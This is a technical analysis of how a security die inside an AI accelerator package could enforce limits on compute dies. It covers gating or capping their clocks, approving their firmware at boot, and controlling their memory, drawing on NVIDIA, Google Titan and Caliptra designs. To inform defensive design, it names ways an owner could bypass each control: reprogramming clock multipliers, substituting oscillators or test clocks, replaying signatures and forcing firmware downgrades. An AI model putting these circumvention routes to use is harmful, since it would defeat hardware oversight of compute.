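A clock signal carries almost no current, so even a very small security die could supply one. However, a compute die receives only a slow reference clock and makes its own fast working clock. The effect of slowing or withholding the reference therefore depends on circuits inside the compute die, and in many chips the logic keeps running.

### How a die makes its working clock

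A processor's logic works in steps timed by a clock. During each step, small storage elements called flip-flops hold their values while the circuits between them calculate new ones. At the next tick, every flip-flop takes in its new value. At 1.8 gigahertz a step lasts 0.56 nanoseconds, and the slowest circuit has to finish within that time. A slower clock gives the circuits more time, so ordinary logic works at any frequency below its maximum.

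The PLL that produces these ticks contains an oscillator with an adjustable frequency. One counter divides the oscillator's output by a number N, and another divides the reference by a number M. A detector compares the two results, and the PLL speeds up or slows down the oscillator until they match. The output frequency is then

f_out = f_ref × N / M

With a 100-megahertz reference, N = 18 and M = 1, the compute die runs at 1.8 gigahertz.

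PLLs are small enough for a die to have several. *Clock Delivery Network Design and Analysis for Interposer-Based 2.5-D Heterogeneous Systems* (Murali, Park and colleagues, 2021) simulates a 64-core processor divided into 27 chiplets, in which each PLL takes up 0.04 square millimetres. *Occamy* (2025) describes a real package with two compute dies and HBM. Each die uses frequency-locked loops, which are closely related to PLLs, to make separate clocks for its compute logic, its peripherals and the electrical interface to the HBM.

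### Why a slower reference may not slow the die

If the security die halves the reference to 50 megahertz, the compute die in the example slows to 0.9 gigahertz. But firmware on the compute die can raise N to 36, which restores 1.8 gigahertz. Processors usually let software change their frequency, because running slower when there is less work saves power. NVIDIA's *Discrete GPU* documentation, for example, explains how a privileged program can request target frequencies for a graphics processor's clocks.

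A frequency cap holds if the compute die's designer fixes the largest permitted ratio of N to M in hardware. The security die would then set the top speed through the reference clock. Firmware could still choose smaller ratios, so normal power management would work.

A PLL's own limits might have the same effect. If the counter could not go above 24, a 50-megahertz reference would produce at most 1.2 gigahertz. But PLLs often accept a wide range of references. *Designing a 2048-Chiplet, 14336-Core Waferscale Processor* (Pal, Liu and colleagues) describes using one that accepts 10 to 133 megahertz. A security designer should not rely on such limits without the compute die's specifications.

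The reference normally comes from an oscillator on the circuit board, so the owner could also defeat the cap by installing a faster one. If the security die only halves the incoming frequency, a 200-megahertz oscillator restores the full 100 megahertz. The security die therefore needs its own accurate oscillator, or at least a way to check the incoming frequency. A simple on-chip oscillator allows only a rough check. Efinix's *Reset Timing*, documentation for a programmable chip, gives a range of 20 to 30 megahertz for an oscillator that is nominally 25.

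### Clocks for links and memory

Slowing a reference clock that also serves the accelerator's links would break them, because the two ends of a fast link have to agree closely on timing. Intel's *LVDS SERDES Specifications* list a permitted range of 100 to 200 megahertz for one family of link circuits, with an accuracy of 100 parts per million, which is an error of 10 kilohertz at 100 megahertz.

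Hardware often has several reference clocks for this reason. The Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* defines a standard accelerator module that plugs into a server board. The module receives a 100-megahertz reference clock for PCIe, an auxiliary 100-megahertz reference clock and, optionally, one at 156.25 megahertz. AMD's *Alveo X3522PV Adaptable Accelerator Card User Guide* (2022) describes a card with separate reference clocks for PCIe, memory, Ethernet and the user's logic. In a package with similar wiring, the security die could control the reference clock for the compute logic and leave the others alone.

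The compute die could then use one of the untouched references instead. If it can switch its main PLL to the PCIe reference, withholding the compute reference achieves little. Neighbouring dies are another source, because many die-to-die links send a clock along with the data. Occamy's link does this, according to *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026). The security die therefore has to control every clock that can reach the compute logic, and only the compute die's designer can supply a reliable list of those clocks.

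### Passing the reference through the security die

In the simplest design, the security die sits between the board's oscillator and the compute die. The reference clock enters through a package contact, passes through a gate and a buffer on the security die, and crosses the interposer to the compute die. A package like the MI455X, with eight compute dies, would need about eight clock wires across the interposer if each die has its own PLL. Murali and colleagues routed their 100-megahertz reference clock to eight chiplets by hand, in a branching pattern with branches of equal length, and found almost no distortion.

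A clock buffer on the security die would add jitter, which is variation in when successive ticks arrive at one place, and skew, which is the difference in when the same tick arrives at two places. *Development of a high-granularity, high-precision timing readout electronics system* (2026), a paper on electronics for particle detectors, describes a system whose commercial clock buffer adds less than 50 femtoseconds of jitter and less than 20 picoseconds of skew between outputs. Independent jitter adds as the square root of the sum of squares, so a reference clock with 200 femtoseconds of jitter would have at most about 206 after passing through that buffer. A buffer on a security die may be noisier than a specialised part, but its jitter could be many times larger and still be a small fraction of a clock cycle, which lasts about 417,000 femtoseconds at 2.4 gigahertz.

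The added power is also small. Murali and colleagues' design has a version with a PLL in every processor chiplet. In that version, all the clock wires on the interposer, including short 1-gigahertz links as well as the reference, use 110 milliwatts, while the clocks on the chiplets use 1.46 watts.

Noise from the power supply could be a bigger problem. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a review of processors as large as a whole silicon wafer, describes a Tesla design that brings the clock in vertically from below. This avoids long wires but puts the clock circuits close to the voltage regulators, which can add noise to the clock signal. A security die that controlled both power and clock would involve the same trade-off between short clock wires and distance from the regulators.

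A clock signal is easy to generate, so an attacker who can reach the wire between the security die and the compute die could supply a replacement. Reaching it may be hard, since the contacts between chiplets and interposer in Murali and colleagues' design are only 40 micrometres apart. Test connections may offer an easier route. The Open Compute Project's module has a pin for a test clock on its external connector, and each compute chiplet in Pal and colleagues' design starts up on its test clock before switching to a faster one. If a compute die can run its logic from a test clock, the integrator has to route that clock through the security die too.

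### Supplying the full-speed clock

The security die could instead contain the PLL and send the compute die a clock at its working frequency. If the compute die has no clock multiplier of its own, firmware cannot raise the frequency above the security die's cap. The security die could also count the cycles it supplies and enforce a licence for a fixed number of them.

Another version of Murali and colleagues' simulated processor is a partial precedent. All its PLLs are in the cache chiplets, which send a 1.2-gigahertz clock to the processor chiplets beside them. The interposer's wires use 200 milliwatts, almost twice as much as when the PLLs are in the processor chiplets.

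Distance is the main obstacle. In the same simulations, a 1-gigahertz signal degrades noticeably on a passive interposer after 7.5 millimetres, and faster signals degrade sooner. When Murali and colleagues sent a 1-gigahertz clock directly to all the chiplets, reflections made the signal dip to 0.58 volts when it should have stayed at 0.9. A little interference from neighbouring wires could turn such dips into false clock ticks. An 800-square-millimetre compute die is about 28 millimetres across, so the security die would have to sit right beside the contact where the clock enters. An active interposer could contain buffers to restore the signal along the way.

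Passing a fast clock from die to die also distorts it, because each buffer can lengthen one half of the cycle at the expense of the other. Pal and colleagues calculate that a 5 percent distortion per tile could destroy the clock within ten tiles. They invert the clock at every step so that the errors largely cancel, and use a correction circuit for the remainder. Each tile also accepts a clock from any of four neighbours, so that a few faulty chiplets do not stop the rest. This kind of fault tolerance weakens a security die's control, because an attacker who supplies a clock to one die could start the others.

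If the dies are stacked, the wires are much shorter. Pavlidis, Savidis and Friedman built and measured a three-layer stack with the clock's source in the middle layer, and tried three ways of wiring the clock (*Clock Distribution Architectures for 3-D SOI Integrated Circuits*).

| Clock wiring | Largest skew between layers | Share of a 1 GHz cycle | Power of the test block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A branching tree on every layer | 33 ps | 3% | 260 mW |
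| A tree on the middle layer and small local rings on the others | 68 ps | 7% | 168 mW |
| A tree on the middle layer and one large ring on each of the others | 131 ps | 13% | 229 mW |

Each test block had only about 30,000 transistors and was made on an old 180-nanometre process. *Clock Distribution Networks in 3-D Integrated Systems* (Pavlidis, Savidis and Friedman, 2011), the fuller account, averages the skew over several frequencies and ranks the two ring designs in the opposite order. The measurements are therefore better evidence of how large the skew is than of which wiring is best. At 2.4 gigahertz, a skew of 33 to 131 picoseconds would take up 8 to 31 percent of a cycle. By comparison, *Design Space Exploration of Backside Clock Meshes for 2 nm GAAFET BSPDN* (2026) simulates clock networks inside a small modern processor and finds skews of about 7 to 32 picoseconds.

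Clock skew between dies matters only if they exchange data synchronously. A constant delay between the security die and a single compute die does no harm. With several compute dies, designers could also treat the clocks as unrelated and resynchronise the data at each link. *ControlPULPlet* (2024), which describes a controller for packages with several dies, reports that this takes up to three extra cycles on the receiving side.

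A security die cannot drive the whole clock network of a large processor, because delivering a tick to every flip-flop takes a lot of power. *Resonant clock mega-mesh for the IBM z13TM* (Shan, Restle and colleagues, 2015) reports a design that halved the power of the final clock mesh, saving 8 percent of the chip's total power. So the mesh would otherwise have used about 16 percent, and the same share of a 1,200-watt accelerator would be roughly 190 watts. The security die would instead send one clean clock signal, which buffers on the compute die would distribute to the flip-flops.

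### Commanding clock gates inside the compute die

A clock gate is a small circuit that passes or blocks the clock signal to one part of a die. Processors already contain many of them, because blocking the clock to idle circuits saves power. Occamy's software can stop the clocks of its compute groups, die-to-die link and HBM system by writing to control registers.

The security die would need only one wire to a master gate, or a serial connection for finer control. This would add almost no power, and no jitter or skew, since the clock itself would stay on the compute die. The security die could stop one block at a time, which would avoid the voltage overshoot of a sudden stop.

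The clock gates must respond only to the security die. If the compute die's firmware can write to the registers that control the gates, an owner who replaces that firmware can reopen them.

The Open Compute Project's specification for current accelerator modules already includes an emergency power-reduction pin and a pair of pins that select one of four levels, from normal power to maximum reduction. Each accelerator's maker decides what the levels do. A security die that controlled these pins could slow the accelerator without any new circuits, but only if the accelerator responded to them.

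Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting the control inside the compute die, using thousands of small security blocks that each halt a piece of essential logic when their permission runs out. This would be much harder to bypass than a single clock gate, but would require far more work from the compute die's designer.

### What happens when the reference disappears

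A PLL contains an oscillator that keeps running when the reference stops. Altera's *What is the behavior of the phase-locked loop (PLL) output clock(s)* (2021) reports that in one family of programmable chips, the oscillator drifts down to its lowest frequency and stays there. That frequency is nominally 200 megahertz but varies between production batches. When the reference returns, the PLL locks onto it again. A 1.8-gigahertz compute die that behaved the same way would continue at about a ninth of its normal speed.

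Some PLLs would hardly slow down if the security die withheld their reference clock. Texas Instruments (2024) describes a digital PLL with a holdover mode, which keeps the output at a stored average of past settings when the reference fails. This is useful in a network that must keep running through a brief fault, but it would also let a compute die's logic run at nearly full speed without the reference.

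Other chips have a backup clock. A motor controller must stop the motor safely even if its clock crystal breaks, so its processor must run without the crystal. A data sheet for one family of microcontrollers (Texas Instruments, 2007) describes a "limp mode" in which the chip continues at 1 to 5 megahertz. A later family (Texas Instruments, 2012) also has two internal oscillators that need no outside connection.

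Accelerator makers publish little about what their PLLs do, so this evidence comes from simpler chips. It still shows that removing the reference clock is not a reliable way to stop a die. The compute die's designer can make it reliable by adding a circuit that detects the loss of lock and closes the main clock gate.

Withholding the reference clock from the start is more effective than removing it later. Texas Instruments specifies limp mode to work after a normal clock has been present, but not from power-up. According to a Motorola manual, both the reference and the PLL must work before the chip can leave reset. A security die could therefore remove the reference and then force a restart through the reset line.

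### Oscillators inside the compute die

A compute die can also contain a complete clock source of its own. The simplest is a ring oscillator, an odd number of inverters connected in a loop. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so a loop with an odd number of them never settles. Its frequency is

f = 1 / (2 × n × t)

where n is the number of inverters and t is the delay of each. With 31 inverters and an assumed delay of 8 picoseconds, the loop runs at about 2 gigahertz. Each inverter needs two transistors, so the whole oscillator has 62. Petrie cites a random number generator built from a ring oscillator with 70 transistors. The MI455X has 320 billion.

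A ring oscillator's frequency changes with temperature and voltage, but the logic only needs the clock to stay below the logic's maximum frequency. Ring oscillators can also clock a large die. *PALS* (2023) simulates a 32 by 32 grid of local ring oscillators that adjust to their neighbours instead of following a central clock. They run at 2 gigahertz with a worst-case offset of 20 picoseconds.

An owner can't add a ring oscillator to a finished die, so the risk is that the designer includes one, either as an honest backup or to deliberately bypass the security die. An audit would have to establish that no ring oscillator can clock the compute logic except through a gate that the security die controls. Banning ring oscillators altogether would not work, because PLLs and random number generators use them.

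### Pausing and resuming

Stopping the clock, if it works, is about as fast as cutting the power directly at the die. A gate after the PLL blocks the next tick, which is less than half a nanosecond away at 2.4 gigahertz, although the command and the clock network add some delay.

Unlike cutting the power, stopping the clock leaves the die's data intact. Most processor logic is static, meaning its transistors hold each value as long as the power stays on, so work can resume from the exact step where it stopped. But some fast circuits are dynamic and store values as charge that leaks away, so the designer has to avoid these circuits or save their contents before the clock stops.

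Resuming the clock takes only a few cycles if the PLL kept running while the clock was gated. If the PLL lost its reference, it has to lock again, which takes about 110 nanoseconds in a simulation of Murali and colleagues' design and 0.5 to 0.75 milliseconds in a commercial chip, according to Efinix. A restart after a power cut takes much longer, because the Open Compute Project's specification requires the board to wait at least 100 milliseconds after the module's voltages are ready before releasing the PCIe reset, and the firmware still has to load after that.

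A security die that can pause the clock quickly could limit the compute die's average speed whatever multiplier the firmware sets. Letting the clock run for only 100 microseconds in every millisecond would cut the average speed by 90 percent. Voltage limits cannot reduce the speed that much. The links and their clocks would have to stay on during the pauses. Microchip's *Reference Clock Disruptions* warns that losing the reference clock can leave a link's control circuits stuck.

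After a detected break-in, the security die should still cut the power, because a paused die keeps its data.

### Keeping the HBM's contents

HBM stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away, so the data must be refreshed (read and rewritten) at regular intervals. The memory controller normally schedules this. Intel's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM2) Interface FPGA IP User Guide* (2024) shows that the required interval ranges from four times the standard interval when the memory is cool to a quarter of it when the memory is hot. HBM beside a busy compute die gets hot, so it needs frequent refreshing.

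Whether a stopped clock interrupts the memory refreshes depends on where the memory controller is. The MI455X's controllers are not on its compute dies, so they would keep working. In Occamy, the controller shares a clock with the compute logic, so stopping that clock at its source would also stop the refreshes, and the data would decay.

The alternative is self-refresh, in which the memory uses an internal counter and needs no outside clock. JEDEC's HBM standard includes self-refresh modes. The memory has to enter this mode before its clock slows or stops. Microchip's *SDRAM Self-Refresh Mode* gives this rule for ordinary memory chips.

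If the memory controller is on the compute die, the security die would first signal it to finish its outstanding reads and writes and put every HBM channel into self-refresh. Once the controller confirmed this, the security die would stop the clock. ManualsLib's *Clock control when setting or canceling hardware STOP mode*, a processor manual, prescribes the same order of request, acknowledgement and stop. As with an orderly power cut, the security die would go ahead if the controller didn't confirm within a set time, and the owner would then lose the contents of the memory.

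## Can it decide what firmware the compute die starts with?

Large server operators already use separate chips to control the firmware a processor starts with, and a security die could do the same inside the package. Its control would depend on whether the compute die checks where its firmware comes from, which is possible because firmware is data, unlike a voltage or a clock signal. A compute die that checks nothing will run firmware from any source, but it is much harder to start without the security die if it requires that die's approval.

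### How secure boot works

Secure boot is a chain of checks in which each program verifies the next one before starting it. The chain starts in the boot ROM because nobody can alter the code there. A typical sequence has five steps.

1. The boot ROM copies the first piece of firmware into the die's own memory, so that nobody outside can change it after the check.
2. It reads the maker's public key, which often arrives with the firmware, and calculates the key's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. It stops if the result differs from a hash stored in the die.
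3. It uses the key to check the signature on the firmware. Only someone with the maker's private key could have made a signature that passes.
4. It compares the firmware's version number with the lowest version the die allows. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the signature alone would not stop an owner from going back to it.
5. It starts the firmware, which checks the next, larger piece in the same way.

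The die usually keeps the key's hash and the lowest permitted version in fuses, tiny links that can change state only once. Intel's Boot Guard stores its key this way, according to *Securing the Boot Process*, an article in Communications of the ACM. Once a computer's manufacturer has enabled Boot Guard, nobody can disable it, and the processor starts only firmware signed by Intel or that manufacturer. A version counter might use one fuse each time the lowest permitted version rises. If a rule required new firmware every three months, 32 fuses would last eight years.

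These checks establish who made the firmware, but *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that they cannot guarantee that it has no flaws or that its maker has not since withdrawn it. The checks can also fail. In 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson described a flaw that let unsigned firmware start normally on machines with Boot Guard.

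### A chip between the processor and its firmware

Secure boot of this kind leaves the processor's maker in charge of the keys. Google wanted its own check that would work on hardware from many makers, so it built a separate security chip called Titan. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, 2017) explains that the makers' mechanisms were not enough because each one works only on its maker's products, is hard for outsiders to inspect, and does not cover the other firmware on the board, such as the network card's.

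A processor usually reads its first firmware from a flash memory chip over SPI (serial peripheral interface), a slow link with only a few wires. Titan sits between the processor and the flash chip, so every read passes through it. It is also connected to the board's power and reset circuits, and can put the board into reset and hold it there at any time. A Trusted Platform Module, the security chip in most computers, is outside the boot path, so the machine can run without using it until a program needs a key it holds.

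When the power comes on, Titan holds the machine in reset while it runs its own boot ROM, tests its memory, and verifies and loads its own firmware. It then verifies the contents of the flash chip and signals that the machine may leave reset. The processor fetches its first instruction only after that.

McCune and Altherr tried this arrangement with the firmware of an Intel chipset, a network card and a baseboard management controller (BMC), the small computer that operators use to manage a server remotely. Titan also worked alongside Boot Guard, so an attacker would have to defeat both, and a dishonest employee of one company could not do that alone. This is good evidence for the firmware gate, because Google tested the design in production servers without needing the processor's maker to change anything.

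The main drawback was that reading the firmware took longer. SPI leaves no pause in which a chip in the middle can decide whether to allow a read, so Google ran the link more slowly than normal. At 50 megahertz with one data wire, reading a megabyte takes about 0.17 seconds, and halving the frequency doubles that. To keep updates from adding further delay, Titan can hold two copies of the firmware, writing and verifying the new one while the machine runs on the old one. This takes about twice as much flash memory.

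Add-in cards have less time to spare. The host searches for PCIe devices soon after it starts, and a card may have to boot its own controller before it can respond. McCune and Altherr report that their cards responded in time without special circuits to delay the search, but with tight margins and extra engineering work. A security die that checks an accelerator's firmware would face the same deadline.

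Google was not sure at first that the design would be reliable, so it made boards that could also work with Titan absent or bypassed. McCune and Altherr later found this useful for open server designs, whose buyers can install their own security module. In a package meant to restrict what its owner can do, the same option would let the owner bypass the security die.

### Other separate chips, and two open designs

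Microsoft's Cerberus chip sits on the same kind of link as Titan. According to Microsoft's *Project Cerberus*, it compares a server's firmware with a list of authorised versions and reports the result to a central service, which decides whether the server may join the Azure cloud. A server that fails gets no customers' work. This penalty is effective in Microsoft's own data centres, but would mean little to an owner running its own work on its own machines.

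In a Mac with Apple's T2 chip, the main processor waits in reset until the T2 has started, then loads its firmware from the T2 over a faster variant of SPI. Apple also designed each authorisation of system software to work on only one device. A security die could use both ideas. If it is the compute die's only source of firmware, an attacker cannot replace that firmware just by swapping a flash chip on the board.

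In October 2019 Google released specifications and code for a version of Titan. The project, now called OpenTitan, began as a design for a complete, separate chip, so it is a natural starting point for the logic of a security die.

Caliptra, another open design, is a block that chip designers build into their own processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the project publishes the circuit design and the firmware, and outside reviewers audit them. A designer who uses only the core of Caliptra keeps a separate root of trust on the die. That root of trust starts at the same time as Caliptra and sends it measurements of the firmware, so Caliptra records what the die runs but does not decide it.

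Version 2.0, which the project's roadmap dates to April 2025, can also load the firmware for the die's own controller. It supports "streaming boot", in which the die receives firmware over a two-wire serial link called I3C. Its owner authorisation feature adds the owner's approval to the maker's signature.

Caliptra cannot replace a security die, because the compute die's designer builds Caliptra into the compute die and could alter it. But it could make a security die easier to add. If a compute die already receives its firmware over I3C and requires a second approval, a security die could be at the other end of the link and give that approval. The key for that approval would have to belong to the security die, because an owner who held it could approve any firmware.

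### Putting the guard in the package

The link between a security die and a compute die would need few wires and very little power. The flash chip could stay on the board, since firmware does not need to be secret and the security die can verify whatever it reads. But an attacker who controls the flash chip could return genuine firmware during the check and altered firmware when the compute die loads it.

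The security die can prevent this by keeping the verified copy in its own memory. If that would take too much space, it can instead keep a signed list of hashes, check the list's signature once, and pass on each block of firmware only after its hash matches. A megabyte of firmware divides into 256 blocks of 4 kilobytes, so a list of 48-byte hashes would take 12 kilobytes.

Reset control needs one more wire. On many boards, several devices share a reset line, and any of them can hold the processor in reset by pulling the line low. The processor starts only when all of them have released the line, so an attacker could remove the security die's control by disconnecting it. A safer design makes the line rest at the reset level, so that the compute die starts only while the security die drives the line to the opposite level. The attacker then has to supply that voltage as well as disconnect the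 security die, though this takes almost no current.

### Who checks the firmware in an NVIDIA accelerator

NVIDIA's H100 has both kinds of protection. Its internal security processor, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), has a boot ROM. A separate chip on the board, which NVIDIA calls an external root of trust, guards the flash memory.

A reply in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes the order of the checks. Other researchers attribute the reply to an NVIDIA engineer. The external chip, which controls the flash memory, starts first. It checks the FSP's firmware and loads it, and the FSP's boot ROM then checks the same firmware again. The chain then continues to the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the accelerator, and to SEC2, a processor for encrypted work.

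| Firmware, in order of loading | Where it comes from | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| FSP firmware | Flash memory on the board | The external chip, then the FSP's boot ROM |
| First GSP program | The host's memory | The FSP |
| Main GSP firmware | The host's memory | The first GSP program |
| SEC2 firmware | Not public | Not public; the GSP starts SEC2 |

Product documents confirm that the external chip exists. NVIDIA's *Version 1.0.0*, the firmware release notes for its DGX H100 server, lists an external root of trust on the tray that holds the accelerators. In Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article about another H100 server, the name of the chip's firmware file includes "cec1736". That matches Microchip's CEC1736 controller, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, identifies as the external root of trust.

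The evidence for the double check of the FSP's firmware is weaker, because Gu and colleagues cite the same forum thread for it. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes a similar arrangement in the network switches of its Blackwell racks, where each component with an external root of trust has two flash memories and the external chip signs reports on the contents of both. The evidence for the table's two rows about the GSP is stronger. Gu and colleagues traced that part of the start-up in NVIDIA's open-source driver, and the Linux kernel documentation describes the same process for Hopper and Blackwell.

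NVIDIA signs the GSP's firmware and also controls the identity of the external chips. According to its device attestation documentation, these chips carry certificates that lead back to NVIDIA, and NVIDIA does not support certificates from anyone else. Having two separate checks makes it harder to exploit a flaw in one of them, but no second organisation has a say in what the accelerator runs. The H100 is therefore a precedent for how to wire a security die, but not for making that die independent of the accelerator's vendor.

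Dell's article also shows how the external chip's own firmware can become a weak point. The update program runs on the host and needs direct access to the PCIe hardware. The host's secure boot setting blocks that access, so Dell advises customers to turn the setting off during the update. A security die meant to restrain the owner could not rely on the owner's host for protection, so it would have to verify every update to its own firmware and reject older versions.

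### What Rubin does

Rubin, which NVIDIA (2026) described in May as ramping into full production, appears to have no external root of trust for its accelerators. The firmware inventory in NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72 Update Examples* lists external roots of trust only for a tray's management controllers. The inventory for the equivalent Blackwell tray, in NVIDIA's *GB200 NVL Update Examples*, also lists them for the host processors and programmable logic chips, but not for the four accelerators.

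The network switches have changed in the same direction. The Blackwell inventory lists an external root of trust for each of two switch chips, and the Rubin inventory lists none. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* introduces attestation, the signed reporting of a device's firmware, in the new NVLink 6 switch chip itself. NVIDIA seems to be moving these functions from separate chips into the chips they protect.

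That conclusion is an inference, because the inventories list firmware that an operator can see and update, and a chip could be on the board without appearing in them. They also do not show whether Rubin's internal security processor works as the FSP does in Hopper and Blackwell, or whether Rubin contains Caliptra. If the inference is right, a security die for a later NVIDIA accelerator could not simply replace an existing external chip, and NVIDIA would have to reopen a path that it has closed.

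The Rubin instructions also show how an owner can return to old firmware. The update program rejects a version older than the installed one, but an operator can override this by adding a "force update" setting to a file. The accelerator's fuses may still block some old versions, but the instructions do not cover this. To enforce a rule that firmware must be recent, the security die would have to control the lowest permitted version and prevent the operator from changing it.

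### Firmware that arrives from the host

The GSP's firmware would not pass through a security die that guards the flash memory, because the host supplies it. NVIDIA distributes this firmware with its driver, which puts the files in ordinary host memory and sends the FSP a message with the first program's address, hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies that program, verifies it and starts it. The program then reserves some of the accelerator's memory, copies in the main GSP firmware, verifies it and starts it.

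The security die could still prevent the whole start-up by withholding the FSP's firmware, since the FSP has to be running before it can accept anything from the host. But the security die could not choose between versions of the GSP firmware, which matters if one version contains a flaw or if a regulator has approved only one.

The security die could inspect the PCIe traffic itself, but this small die would then have to handle all the data passing between host and accelerator to find a few files. It would have much less to process if the FSP sent it a 48-byte hash of each program and waited for approval. NVIDIA would have to change the FSP's firmware to support this, and the FSP would have to calculate the hash from its own copy of the program, because the host could put a false hash in its message.

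The security die's approval would have to cover every route for starting firmware on the compute die. Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver that, from Blackwell on, the GSP can also start through SEC2. Debugging connections and recovery modes, which let a technician reload a device whose firmware is damaged, could provide other routes. The integrator has to disable each route or make it require the security die's permission.

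Changing some settings can alter the accelerator's behaviour without new firmware. The Linux kernel documentation describes a way to read and change settings through the FSP, including those for memory error correction, encrypted operation and the links between accelerators. Some of these settings are stored permanently and take effect at the next start. A security die that approves firmware by its hash would miss a change to these settings unless it checked them separately.

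### What the compute die will accept

If an attacker opens the package and connects a flash chip to the compute die's firmware input in place of the security die, the result depends on what the compute die checks.

If the compute die accepts any firmware, the attacker can start it, because suitable firmware is easy to obtain. This also lets an outside authority have the security die load firmware that the authority wrote or modified itself, for example to cap the clock frequency. However, the attacker could load firmware without the cap.

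A die that accepts only firmware signed by its maker will also start for an attacker who has a copy of that firmware. Copies are easy to get, since NVIDIA distributes much of its firmware with its drivers and an attacker could read the rest from the flash memory of another accelerator. The signature check stops the attacker from changing the firmware, for instance to remove a speed limit, but the ordinary firmware will still start the die without permission and run it at full speed. The check also prevents the authority from loading its own firmware without the maker's help.

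If the compute die also requires the security die's signature, the attacker's flash chip may not be enough to control which firmware the compute die starts with. NVIDIA has built something similar in its DRIVE computers for cars, which shows that requiring a second organisation's signature is practical. According to NVIDIA's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries*, two pieces of DRIVE firmware carry signatures from both NVIDIA and the company that builds the product, and the computer validates them in two steps.

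But an attacker who records a file's signature can reuse it. If every compute die accepted the same signature, one recording would start them all. If the signed data included the die's serial number, the recording would work on only one die, but the attacker could still start that die any number of times. To prevent this, the compute die could send a new random number at every start, and the security die would sign it together with the compute die's serial number and the firmware's hash.

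A decryption key can serve the same purpose, with similar weaknesses. If the security die sends the same key at every start, an attacker who captures it no longer needs the security die. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the compute die will also run unencrypted firmware, an attacker needs only one leaked copy of the decrypted firmware. Encryption hides the firmware from people looking for flaws, which also makes independent auditing harder.

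The compute die also needs a way to recognise the genuine security die. During assembly, the package integrator could write the hash of the security die's public key into the compute die's fuses. The two dies would then work only with each other, and a replacement security die would need a key that the compute die already trusts. An integrator that wrote its own key into the fuses could approve firmware without the security die, so auditors would have to check this step in the factory or read the fuses afterwards.

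### Control after start-up

The compute die needs its firmware source only at start-up, so an owner could get permission for a legitimate start and then do forbidden work for months without restarting. A flaw in the firmware might also let an attacker take control while it runs, which start-up checks would not detect.

Forcing the compute die to restart would let the security die decide again which firmware it starts with. A restart also removes malicious code held only in the compute die's working memory, but not code that has written itself to the flash chip. This is another reason for the security die to verify the flash at every start and control all writes to it.

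A processor may have several kinds of reset, and some leave part of the firmware running. NVIDIA tells operators to switch the mains power off and on to activate new firmware, which suggests that a reset that leaves the power on does not reload all of it. So the security die needs a reset line that sends the compute die back to its boot ROM. If the designer has not provided one, the security die has to cut the compute die's power.

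The cost depends on how often the restarts happen. If each takes R minutes and the accelerator works for T minutes in between, the share of time lost is

R / (T + R)

NVIDIA allows up to five minutes for a tray's management controller to return after a power cycle. If that were the whole delay, a daily restart would take up about 0.35 percent of the accelerator's time, and a restart after every eight hours of work about 1 percent. Loading the operating system, the firmware and the job would add to the delay.

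When thousands of accelerators share a job, the timing of restarts matters more than the average downtime. If 16,000 accelerators each restarted once a day at different times, the job would be interrupted every 5.4 seconds on average. They would have to restart together, just after the job saved its progress. The security dies would therefore need a common schedule, or at least a window in which the operator could choose the restart time.

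The security die could avoid the interruptions by repeatedly challenging the compute die. It would send a random number, and the compute die would return it with a signed list of the firmware it had loaded. If the answer was wrong or late, the security die would force a restart or cut the power. NVIDIA already has most of what this requires. Gu and colleagues explain that the H100 derives its signing key from a secret in its fuses combined with measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would produce a different key and the signature would not match.

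The security die should accept answers only from the compute dies in its own package. Otherwise an owner could forward the question to another accelerator that was running approved firmware. A correct answer only shows which firmware the compute die loaded. If an attacker has since taken over the running firmware, the compute die might still answer correctly, unless the circuit that answers is separate from the processor under attack and can recheck the code in memory.

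The security die would have more control if the challenges came from the compute die. The compute die would regularly send the security die a random number and stop if it didn't receive a valid signature in time, so the security die would have to keep renewing permission throughout the run. Cutting the reset wire would not help an attacker, because the compute die would stop itself.

The timer for these challenges could be a circuit or part of the firmware. A circuit is safer but has to be in the compute die's original design. A firmware timer could work on existing hardware if the maker wrote and signed a firmware version that included it, and the security die could then refuse to start the compute die with any other version. The protection would last only until someone found a flaw that let them switch the timer off, or gained access to the firmware input and loaded an older signed version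 without a timer.

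## Can it stand between the compute die and its memory?

Cutting a compute die off from its HBM would stall almost any large AI job within microseconds. It would also be harder to bypass than a power or clock gate, because an attacker would have to reconnect thousands of fine wires or supply new memory. But a small security die cannot easily carry the 23.3 terabytes per second that the MI455X moves to and from memory, so the practical designs either put security logic where the traffic already passes or control the memory without handling its traffic.

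### How a compute die drives a stack

An HBM4 stack's 2,048-bit interface is divided into 32 channels, according to *HBM3E vs HBM4* (Sean, 2026). Each channel therefore has 64 data wires. It also has its own command wires and works independently of the others.

The memory cells in a channel form grids of rows and columns. To read, the memory controller sends one command to open a row and another to select columns, and the data comes back a fixed number of clock cycles later. The controller must also leave minimum gaps between commands and schedule the refreshes. The memory cannot signal that it needs more time, so both sides must follow the same timing. A circuit called the PHY (physical interface) sends and receives the electrical signals, and the start-up firmware tunes its timing.

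JEDEC's standard fixes this interface. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) explains that any memory maker's stack can therefore work with any compliant processor, but the processor has to include the standard PHY. It estimates that HBM logic and PHYs fill about 16 percent of Rubin's compute dies. This suggests that Rubin's memory controllers are on its compute dies, unlike those of the MI455X.

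A stack's bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each.

| Memory | Speed per wire | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 in the MI455X | 7.6 Gb/s | 1.9 TB/s |
| Samsung's HBM4 | up to about 11.7 Gb/s | up to about 3 TB/s |
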